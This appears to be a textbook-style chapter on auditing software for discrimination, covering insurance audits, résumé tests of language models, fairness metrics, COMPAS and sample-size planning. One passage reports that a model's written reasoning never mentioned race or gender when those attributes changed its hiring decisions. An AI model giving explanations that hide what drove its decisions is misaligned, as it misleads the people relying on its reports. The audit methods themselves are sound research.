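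### An audit of Italian car insurance

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, used invented driver profiles to test prices on a popular comparison website. EU law forbids insurers to use gender directly in setting premiums, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator asked companies to stop using country of birth. The website still required both before it returned any quotes. The team took its criterion from these rules, which was that the price should stay the same when only the protected attribute changes:

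f(s, x) = f(s′, x)

Here f is the price, s and s′ are two values of the protected attribute, such as two birthplaces, and x is everything else about the driver.

The profiles combined two genders, six birthplaces, three ages (18, 25 and 32), three cities of residence, two cars, two annual mileages and six claims histories, which makes 2,592 combinations. The researchers removed the 432 in which an 18-year-old drove the more powerful car, which Italian law forbids, and submitted the other 2,160 over 17 days in July 2020. Every driver was employed, single and childless.

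Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the driver. A company may update its model or run an A/B test, showing customers different versions of a service to compare the results. The researchers therefore grouped the queries into 180 blocks of 12, with one query for each combination of gender and birthplace, and sent each block in random order, usually within a single browser session. They then repeated the block's first query. Any price difference between the two had to come from something other than the driver's profile. Because of a design error, they ran this control for only the last 71 blocks.

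The website returned 19,608 quotes from nine companies. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes for each pair of otherwise identical drivers. A positive figure means the driver named first got the higher price.

| Comparison | Median difference | Pairs within €5 | Range of the middle 90% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome vs Milan | €7 | 5% | −€202 to €240 |
| Born in Naples vs Milan | €53 | 6% | −€50 to €331 |
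| Born in Romania vs Milan | €39 | 9% | −€86 to €225 |
| Born in Ghana vs Milan | €84 | 5% | −€48 to €521 |
| Born in Laos vs Milan | €78 | 6% | −€60 to €437 |
| Woman vs man | €0 | 39% | −€173 to €187 |
| Identical queries | €0 | 89% | −€6 to €11 |

Birthplace mostly favored drivers born in Milan. Neither men nor women consistently got higher prices, but 61 percent of the pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 11 percent of the identical queries. An auditor who compared only the average prices for men and women would have missed these differences.

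Some of the gap came from missing offers. The researchers looked at the 5 percent of gender pairs in which the cheapest quote favored the man most. In 84 percent of these pairs, the company that gave the man his cheapest quote did not appear on the woman's page.

To check whether the comparison website caused the differences, the team collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer in December 2020. The median surcharge for being born in Ghana or Laos was €213, and the highest exceeded €1,000. Only about 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so the insurer could hardly have estimated their risk from past claims. In the profiles, the driver had also arrived in Italy two years before getting a license, so the surcharge was unlikely to be for learning to drive abroad.

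The audit could not establish how much more foreign-born drivers pay in total, because its profiles did not represent the Italian driving population and it recorded quotes rather than sales. It also tested only the direct use of gender and birthplace, so it would not detect whether insurers charge more in cities where many immigrants live.

Drivers can no longer easily make the comparison themselves. One driver in AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* explains that he cannot see the difference because insurers already hold his personal details, linked to his tax code.

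Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, adding marital status, education and profession. On the same measure, drivers born in Morocco got quotes a median €252 higher than drivers born in Milan, and the differences for China and Naples were €128 and €113. The median difference for gender was again zero. The Naples figure is about twice that of 2020, but this does not show that discrimination grew, because the researchers tested a different mix of drivers and the website returned quotes from six companies instead of nine. Because the website blocked automated collection, the team had to enter some queries by hand and drop some profiles, including all the 18-year-olds. The website's operator therefore indirectly influenced which cases the team could test.

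### Unrealistic people and hidden inputs

The 18-year-old with a powerful car was easy to exclude because the law rules him out. Other unrealistic test cases are harder to spot. If a tester replaces "Emily" with "Ryan" on a résumé that lists a women's engineering society, the software may react to the contradiction. If the tester removes the society from both versions, the test may miss what triggers discrimination. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's". A test that changed only first names could have missed that bias.

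A cue may also convey more or less than the tester intended. "Mrs." indicates marital status as well as gender, and a college may suggest prestige or region as well as race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) checked whether language models recognized the ethnic group each test résumé was meant to signal. The models almost always did so for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48 percent of the time for the Native American versions and 8 percent for the white ones. When the models ranked white and Native American applicants lower, they may have been responding to an unclear signal rather than to the group.

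*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses 60,800 résumés built from population statistics instead of inserting traits by hand, so education, work history and demographic details go together much as they do in real life. This makes the people more plausible, but it also means that two groups will differ in their qualifications. The researchers then have to work out how much of a score gap comes from job-relevant qualifications and how much from proxies, which requires assumptions about what causes what.

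Even a realistic pair of test cases can give a misleading result if they differ in a hidden input such as account history. Suppose a tester compares the job advertisements shown to a man's account and a woman's account, but has used the man's account for a month longer. Any difference in the advertisements could come from gender or from the extra month of browsing. The tester can open both accounts on the same day and give them the same history, but neither will resemble an account that someone has used for ten years.

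Random ordering, as in the Italian audit, prevents changes over time from consistently affecting one group more than the other. It doesn't help with an input that stays fixed throughout the test, such as the tester's location, so even a fair comparison may not apply to customers elsewhere.

The tester also needs to know how the system reacts to edits unrelated to the trait. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models for retrieving résumés could be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. If a trivial edit changes an applicant's rank as much as a new name does, the name test alone is weak evidence of discrimination.

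### Résumé tests on language models

Employers now use large language models to screen and summarize applications, and researchers can test these models with far more matched résumés than they could send to employers. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name, and each pair was matched to one of about 6,000 real US job openings. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer the candidate a phone interview.

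Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer cancel out, so the gap depends on the rest. For GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, only the white candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favor of white candidates

Of the 13 models released from 2024 onward, nine significantly favored Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favored women, while GPT-3.5-turbo favored men. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model. Auditors who test for discrimination in only one direction could miss such a reversal.

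*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives reason to doubt that results from simple test prompts hold in practice. Karvonen and Marks tested commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, partly with real résumés from the information technology sector. With a short prompt that told the model not to discriminate, gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. When they kept that instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap in any of the tests was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black and female candidates.

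Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap that the company description had caused, but the gap returned when the researchers added that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get an interview. Removing the company's statements about diversity, which the researchers suspected were responsible, made little difference. When Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either, so the researchers could detect the effect by comparing matched pairs but not by reading the explanations.

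Most of these prompts still lacked a detailed job description, and they tested only the model, which is usually just one component of the product an employer buys. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) reports an audit of a CV sorter in actual use. A language model wrote 300 CVs for a real academic vacancy, 75 at each of four levels of qualification. The auditors converted them to PDF so that the test also covered the software that reads documents. Synthetic CVs avoid exposing real applicants, but they may be too easy to tell apart. CVs at the same level shared more phrases with each other than with those at other levels, so a sorter could do well partly by recognizing wording that real applicants would not use.

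The result may also depend on which decision the auditor tests. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Every model's average estimate was higher for men in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The DeepSeek model they tested, acting as a recruiter, gave higher estimates for a male name and pronouns even when the rest of the text was the same. But in Gao and colleagues' test, a DeepSeek model was more likely to offer women an interview. An audit of interview offers alone and an audit of salary estimates alone could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is at a disadvantage.

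Most of Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effects, they took 300 résumés and combined each gender's name and pronouns with each style of wording. The masculine wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of four models and two roles, but the male name and pronouns did so in only four. The name and pronouns had no detectable effect for GPT-4o-mini. In the main experiment, this model would have appeared to respond to gender itself, when it was mostly responding to the wording.

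Some effects have no consistent direction. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four models write 982,656 summaries of synthetic résumés, giving each résumé eight names that signaled different combinations of race and gender. The facts in the summaries barely changed with the name, but the sentence assessing the candidate's suitability varied slightly, with the largest differences in a small number of cases. In simulated hiring decisions based on the summaries, the name made individual decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. A comparison of average selection rates could miss this instability, even though an applicant may lose an interview because of it.

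### Random answers and changing models

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Suppose a model returns "yes" for a particular résumé 70 percent of the time. Two identical queries will produce different answers with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. A tester who submits the résumé once as Emily and once as Lakisha, and gets different answers, has therefore learned very little. She has to repeat both queries and compare how often each name gets a "yes", using more repeats to detect a smaller gap.

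Testers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time. Gao and colleagues did this and treated each answer as fixed. But even then, the computing systems that run these models don't guarantee identical results. Nghiem and colleagues also had the models choose the most probable words, and still ran every case twice. They measured the overlap J between two summaries as the number of distinct words in both, divided by the number in either, and calculated:

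Δ = J(different names) − J(same name, run twice)

If Δ is negative, changing the name altered the wording more than chance did. Δ was slightly negative for all four models. A temperature of zero may be unrealistic, since an employer's product could use a higher setting and give applicants more variable answers.

Repeating queries does not help if the model changes during the test. Vendors sometimes update models without announcing it, and the new version may behave differently. In Gao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favored white candidates, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favored Black candidates by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 showed no clear gap. An employer would have learned little about each new model from an audit of the previous one.

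Keita and colleagues ran into several versions of this problem. For a small experiment with repeated prompts, they requested a specific dated version of GPT-4o-mini so it could not change partway through. They could not include GPT-3.5 when they later wanted to separate the effect of names from that of wording, because OpenAI had retired it. More than 40 percent of the salary estimates from Mistral's model in the senior role came from a later run on their own computers. They warn readers not to attribute differences between models or roles to the model or role alone.

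A tester needs to save the date, the model version, the full prompt, the settings and the unedited answer for every query. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing Algorithms* that the content algorithms select is constantly changing and short-lived, so she may be unable to collect it again. Mixing the two groups' queries together also helps, because an update halfway through then affects both. If she sends all the men's applications on Monday and all the women's on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like discrimination.

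## Deciding which outputs count as a failure

A tester who has saved every query and answer still has to decide which answers are wrong. Software engineers call the means of deciding this a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. A pocket calculator is easy to test because anyone can work out that 12 × 12 is 144. BOSCO was nearly as easy, since a decree specifies who qualifies for the electricity discount. But a tester can't look up in a decree which of two applicants would do a job better, or whether a particular borrower will repay.

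*Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the research, describes two kinds of oracle that testers use to check software for discrimination. Testers either compare statistics between groups or state in advance how the output should respond when an input changes. Many of the statistics depend on recorded outcomes, which can be wrong or missing.

### When the recorded answer is wrong or missing

A model that predicts crime usually has only arrest records to learn from. Suppose such a model treats two groups of 1,000 people exactly alike. In each group, 100 people commit another crime, and the model flags 150 people, 80 of them correctly. The police, however, arrest 75 percent of the offenders in group A and only 50 percent of those in group B. An auditor who takes arrests as the ground truth will count 60 correct flags out of 150 in group A (40 percent) and 40 out of 150 in group B (27 percent).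 She will conclude that the model's flags are wrong more often in group B, when in fact 53 percent are correct in both groups.

The auditor can also miss a bias that exists. If the developers trained the model on the same arrest records she uses as her oracle, it would learn to give group A higher scores, and later arrests would seem to confirm those scores. The audit could not detect this bias because the records contain it too.

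Other outcomes are never observed because the decision itself prevents them. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those 600 repay. The auditor can calculate that 90 percent of the approvals were sound. But to calculate what share of the reliable applicants got a loan, she also needs to know how many of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. That share could be anywhere from 57 percent (540 of 940), if all 400 would have repaid, to 100 percent, if none would have.

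A welfare office does not learn whether the claims it paid without investigation were fraudulent, just as a lender does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The office can fill this gap by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims, and the lender can do so by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. Both methods cost money, and the office needs a large sample if fraud is rare.

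### Four rates for two groups

Suppose the office has done this work and knows whether each person committed fraud. Its fraud model has checked 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud, flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 40 |
| Honest, flagged (false positives, FP) | 100 | 50 |
| Committed fraud, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 10 |
| Honest, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 800 | 900 |

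An auditor can calculate several rates from these counts and require the two groups to match on any of them.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 18% | 9% |
| True positive rate: share of fraudsters the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate: share of honest people the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 11.1% | 5.3% |
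| Precision: share of flags that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 44% | 44% |

The model catches the same share of fraudsters in both groups, and a flagged person is equally likely to be a fraudster in either group. But an honest member of group A is twice as likely to be investigated as an honest member of group B.

Two common criteria use only the flag rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between them, here 18 − 9 = 9 percentage points. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as a warning sign. Being selected is desirable in hiring but being flagged for fraud is not, so the auditor of a fraud model must decide whether "selected" means flagged or not flagged. If it means flagged, the ratio is 9/18 = 0.50, far below the benchmark. If it means not flagged, the same decisions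 give rates of 82 and 91 percent and a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

The parity gap is 9 points either way, but it doesn't account for how high or low the hiring rates are. An employer who hires 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women has a gap of 1 point and an impact ratio of 0.50. An employer who hires 90 percent of men and 75 percent of women has a gap of 15 points and a ratio of 0.83. An auditor who reports only one of the two measures can make either employer look better.

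Neither criterion requires ground truth, so auditors can use both when nobody knows who committed fraud. But they don't measure whether the flags are correct. An office could investigate the people most likely to have committed fraud in one group and pick people at random from the other, and it would satisfy both criteria as long as the numbers matched.

### Why the criteria conflict

The base rate p, the share of people who committed fraud, is 10 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. This difference makes it impossible to equalize all four rates across the groups.

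The reason is simple arithmetic. Precision determines how many false flags accompany each correct one. At 44 percent, there are 100 false flags for every 80 correct ones, or 1.25 each. The number of correct flags is the true positive rate times the number of fraudsters. Multiplying the two gives the number of honest people flagged, and dividing that by the number of honest people gives the false positive rate:

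false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

- Group A: 0.8 × 1.25 × 100/900 = 11.1 percent
- Group B: 0.8 × 1.25 × 50/950 = 5.3 percent

When the true positive rate and the precision are the same for both groups, only the last term can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. The flag rate equals the true positive rate times p, divided by the precision, so it must also be twice as high in group A. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, but eliminating false positives would remove only part of it. Precision would be 100 percent and the false positive rate zero in both groups, but if the model caught the same share of fraudsters in each, its flag rate would still be twice as high in group A.

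The office could equalize the false positive rates by lowering the threshold for group B until the model flags 11.1 percent of its honest members, or about 106 people. Even if the lower threshold caught all 50 fraudsters in the group, only 50 of the 156 flags would be correct. Precision in group B would fall from 44 to 32 percent, and the office would investigate 56 more honest people. It could instead raise the threshold for group A, but it would then miss more fraud there.

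Which rate matters most depends on what a wrong decision does to people. If the office stops payments during an investigation, an honest claimant has good reason to care about the false positive rate. A caseworker deciding how far to trust a flag needs the precision, and if it differs between groups, a flag is more likely to be correct for one group than for another. When the records are suspect, as with the arrests above, there is a stronger case for comparing plain flag rates, because any bias in the records carries over into the other three rates.

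### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe and used by US courts. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, partly from a questionnaire they answer when booked into jail. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people rated there in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. It kept the 11,757 who were rated before trial and looked up what happened to them afterwards.

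In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe's guide says the score should predict a new offense in that period. The reporters left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a medium or high score, 5 or above, as a flag, since the guide says these scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. They matched people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 matches.

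The comparison of error rates covers 7,214 people. The first two rows below follow from the published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

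Northpointe replied that ProPublica should have judged the tool by equal precision (the last row). By that standard, the tool treated the two groups about equally. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, preferred a related criterion called calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. They found that COMPAS satisfied it. Both critics could reach the opposite conclusion from ProPublica without disputing its error rates.

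The formula above shows how much of the gap was unavoidable under the company's criterion. If COMPAS had caught 72 percent of white reoffenders with a precision of 63 percent, matching its results for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27 percent, given their base rate of 39 percent. The rate for Black defendants was 45 percent, so 17 of the 21 points between the two groups would have remained.

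That doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates are arrest rates. ProPublica quotes an earlier Canadian study of another risk score, which suggested that bias within the justice system "may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". If the police are quicker to arrest Black people, policing accounts for part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent, and for part of the conflict between the criteria. The Broward data can't show how much.

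The equal precision test is also less favorable to the vendor when it compares men and women. Among people with a high score, 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women, so a judge who read the score the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses made the tool look less accurate by including people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the method takes time into account, so including these people was justified. It had also excluded from this analysis the time people spent locked up, when they had little opportunity to reoffend.

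*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the two-year dataset contains too many reoffenders. Applying a cutoff by screening date lowers their overall share from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it inflates precision, because the extra reoffenders make more of the flags look correct. The figures of 63 and 59 percent, on which the vendor's criterion depends, are therefore too high.

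### Rules about how outputs should change

A tester who doesn't know what score an applicant deserves may still know how the score should change when the application changes. Suppose a hiring tool gives 71 points to an applicant with five years of experience. The tester changes five years to seven, leaves everything else alone, and the score drops to 68. This breaks the rule that more experience must not lower the score, so at least one of the two scores must be wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. Engineers call this a metamorphic test and the rule a metamorphic relation. Such tests are also popular well outside hiring. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) recommends them for software that estimates people's body positions from images, partly because paying people to label the correct answers is expensive.

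A relation can also involve a protected attribute. If a man with five years of experience gets 71 points and an otherwise identical woman with seven years gets 69, gender has outweighed two more years of experience in the tool's scoring. Comparing a man and a woman with the same experience would also reveal a difference, but that difference would be easier to dismiss as trivial.

Someone who knows the field has to write the relations. The rule that more experience should never lower an applicant's score could produce false alarms for a trainee post, where an employer may have a defensible reason to prefer less experience. A rule can also be too weak to catch a useless system. A tool that gives every applicant 50 points would pass this one, because it never lowers anyone's score for having more experience.

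### Comparing one system with another

A second system can also stand in for the missing answers. In differential testing, the tester sends the same cases to two systems that do the same job and looks at where they disagree. If two credit models agree on 9,700 of 10,000 applications, she needs to examine only the other 300 by hand. Civio compared its calculator with BOSCO in this way. When the second system is an older version of the first, engineers call this back-to-back testing, and it is an easy way to find out whom an update has affected.

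The comparison can also inform the choice of model. If a large network and a weighted sum of five inputs make nearly the same decisions, the operator will have trouble explaining why it needs the network, which nobody can interpret.

When two lenders' systems decide the same case differently, the disagreement does not show which system is at fault, and there may be no fault if the lenders have different policies. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because developers tend to make the same mistakes, and two models trained on the same biased records will probably agree on cases where both are wrong. Similarly, an update that exactly reproduces the old version's decisions also reproduces any discrimination in them.

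### Changing the person

The matched pairs in the Italian insurance audit and the résumé tests were simple counterfactual tests, in which only the protected attribute changes. Such tests may reveal little, as the postcode rule shows. The rule does not take ethnicity as an input, so changing a claimant's ethnicity does not change the output. It therefore passes the test for every claimant in town, even though it flags 28.8 percent of group B and 9.8 percent of group A.

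The more ambitious form also changes whatever the attribute influences. It takes four steps.

1. Experts draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each characteristic to those it affects. Here they might draw one from ethnicity to postcode, because housing in the town is segregated.
2. The tester uses data on real claimants to estimate how strong each effect is. In the example, 60 percent of group B live in postcode 4100 and 10 percent of group A do.
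3. For each claimant, she constructs a counterfactual twin with the other ethnicity, and adjusts the postcode to match.
4. She runs both through the system and counts how often the flag changes.

Of every 100 members of group B, 60 live in 4100. If they belonged to group A, only 10 would, so 50 would live elsewhere. Moving out of 4100 would remove the flag from the 38 percent of those 50 who have either a change of income or a missing document, but not both. That is 19 fewer flags per 100 people, which equals the 19-point gap between the two groups, so according to this graph ethnicity explains the whole gap.

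If the experts leave out the arrow from ethnicity to postcode, the same test on the same rule finds nothing. The welfare office could argue that people choose where to live, so the arrow should be removed. An auditor can only partly determine from the data which characteristics cause which, so an auditor who uses a graph should publish it and expect the operator to challenge it. The plain test relies on fewer assumptions, but its twins may have combinations of characteristics that few real people have, and it misses proxies entirely.

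### Searching for a decision that flips

Discrimination may affect only unusual combinations of inputs, which a random set of cases would rarely include. An automated search looks for these combinations. Suppose a credit model approves applicants who score 60 or more. The search program invents an applicant and submits two copies that differ only in gender. The male copy scores 48 and the female copy 47. The program alters the income slightly and drops that change because the gap stays at 1 point. It then adds a recent job change and keeps it because the gap grows to 3 points. After several hundred steps, it may find an applicant who scores 61 as a man and 57 as a woman, and whose loan therefore depends on gender.

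This search works only if the program can choose each query after seeing the last answer (adaptive querying). The other tests don't need this. A tester can write all the cases for a metamorphic or differential test beforehand and have the operator's staff run them, if she is willing to trust the results they return. A counterfactual test with a causal graph requires data on real people to construct the twins, but after that a fixed list is enough. An operator that accepts only lists approved in advance therefore rules out the search, perhaps unintentionally.

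The search is harder if the tester sees only decisions and not scores, because there are no small score differences to enlarge. The tester can instead train an imitation of the system on its answers, run the search on the imitation, and then try the results on the real system. Training the imitation alone can take hundreds or thousands of queries to the real system.

A tester limited to a fixed list of applicants can use pairwise testing, which includes every pair of values from two different inputs at least once. With three inputs that each take three values, nine of the 27 possible applicants are enough. Pairwise testing greatly shortens the list for systems with many inputs, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together.

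A flipped decision proves that the system can treat two otherwise identical people differently because of a protected attribute. It doesn't show how often this happens, since the program searched for the worst case and may have generated a very unusual applicant. No search can cover every input, so the tester also has to decide in advance when to stop, for example after 10,000 attempts, and report that limit in her results.

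### Who sets the threshold

Hardly any real system gives two groups exactly equal rates or obeys a metamorphic relation in every case, so someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure. A metamorphic test can require two thresholds, one for how far a score may fall and another for the share of cases in which it may do so.

The best-known threshold comes from US employment law. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 50 percent of male applicants, hiring less than 40 percent of female applicants would fall below the threshold.

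The guidelines allow exceptions to the benchmark. A difference too small to fail it can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, while a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. An employer that fails the benchmark has not necessarily broken the law, because it can defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job. The agencies ordinarily look first at the hiring process as a whole, and if that passes, they usually don't examine its separate stages. A screening tool that rejects too many women could therefore go unexamined if the interviewers later favor them.

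The benchmark's future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects regardless of what the employer intended. The office argues that nearly every hiring procedure affects some group more than another, so employers come under pressure to make decisions by race to avoid unequal results. On its reading, statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

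New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because the city feared a lawsuit over the disparity. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. A US employer could expect a similar challenge if it responded to a failed audit by lowering its hiring tool's threshold for one ethnic group alone to improve an impact ratio.

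The guidelines were still in effect when the lawyers wrote their opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the withdrawal would leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The EEOC cannot repeal the liability for unequal effects that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026), experts advised employers to keep analyzing their selection rates.

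Some researchers would abandon fixed cutoffs for a different reason. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing one number with a threshold such as four-fifths produces false alarms in small groups, where chance alone can move the ratio, and misses real differences in large ones. An auditor also cannot tell from the number whether a gap comes from a difference in legitimate qualifications. A model that favors women on one input and penalizes them on another can produce equal overall rates for women and men while treating individual women unfairly.

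For most systems outside US hiring, the law sets no threshold. Even New York City's rules for hiring tools require impact ratios but set no minimum. The operator can then choose the threshold, but it has an interest in choosing one that its system already meets. An outside auditor has less to gain from a pass, but could still choose the threshold after seeing the results. A legislature or regulator has the best claim to decide how many honest people an office may wrongly investigate to catch one more fraudster, because that is a political question that testing cannot answer.

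Until a public body decides which outputs count as failures, an auditor can set her criterion and threshold in writing before running the test. She can also take a reference point from the system itself, as the Italian insurance researchers did when they compared the price differences between men and women with those between identical queries.

Publishing the underlying counts also lets readers who reject the auditor's threshold apply their own. When ProPublica reran its comparison counting only high scores (8 to 10) as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, up from about twice as likely. ProPublica also published the number of people behind every rate, so readers who side with Northpointe can calculate the precision for each race from the same tables.

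## How many cases and what data a reliable result needs

Published counts also let readers see how few cases a rate is based on. Suppose a hiring tool would select 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women if it processed everyone who might apply. An auditor tests 100 men and 100 women and finds the same rates. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −6 to 18 points, so the tool might favor women slightly or men heavily. Over many repeated samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true gap 95 percent of the time. With 855 men and 855 women and the same rates, the interval runs from 2 to 10 points, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool favors men.

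### False alarms and missed disparities

An auditor can raise a false alarm about a system that treats the groups equally, or she can miss a disparity that exists. In the hypothesis test that Cen and Alur propose, the law's presumption serves as the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes equal treatment, she calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one she found. She reports a disparity if that probability is below the false alarm rate she accepted in advance, usually 5 percent. The test's power is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent, which means missing one such disparity in five.

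Failing to find a significant gap does not prove that a tool is fair. Cen and Alur raise this point in criticizing New York City's law on hiring tools. They read the law as requiring a "statistically significant" audit without specifying the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and it does comply, collecting more data will not make the result significant.

The same data can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on what the auditor presumes. Suppose the law allows a gap of 5 points, and the tool selects 30 percent of 855 men and 28 percent of 855 women. The uncertainty interval for the gap runs from −2 to 6 points. Because the auditor cannot show whether the gap is above or below 5 points, the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) consider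 the interval more informative than a verdict, and suggest declaring a breach only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit.

### The sample size for two groups

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning an audit. For two groups of equal size with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is:

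m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual decisions vary within each group. For rates of 30 and 24 percent:

m = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036 ≈ 855

An audit needs roughly four times as many cases to detect a gap between groups that is half as large, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the law tolerates some disparity, the auditor instead uses the square of the distance between the gap and the legal limit. That distance may be very small, in which case the audit needs a very large sample.

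| What the auditor wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 30% vs 24%, with 80% power | 855 |
| 30% vs 24%, with 90% power | 1,145 |
| 30% vs 27%, with 80% power | 3,550 |
| That the gap between 30% and 24% exceeds a permitted 5 points, with 80% power | 30,800 |

Comparing error rates takes more people than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of them. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, testing for a gap in true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in selection rates. Rare outcomes require many more. In the fraud example, 5 percent of group B committed fraud, so the welfare office would have to investigate about 17,000 randomly chosen members of the group to find 855 who did.

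### Why matched pairs need fewer queries

An auditor who can submit invented applications can reduce the sample by using matched pairs. Suppose she sends each application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and gets these results:

- The tool selects both versions in 22 percent of pairs.
- It selects only the man in 8 percent.
- It selects only the woman in 2 percent.
- It rejects both in the remaining 68 percent.

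The tool selects 30 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women, as before. But only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. If d is their share of all pairs (0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10) and g is the gap (0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06), the number of pairs needed is:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g² ≈ 215

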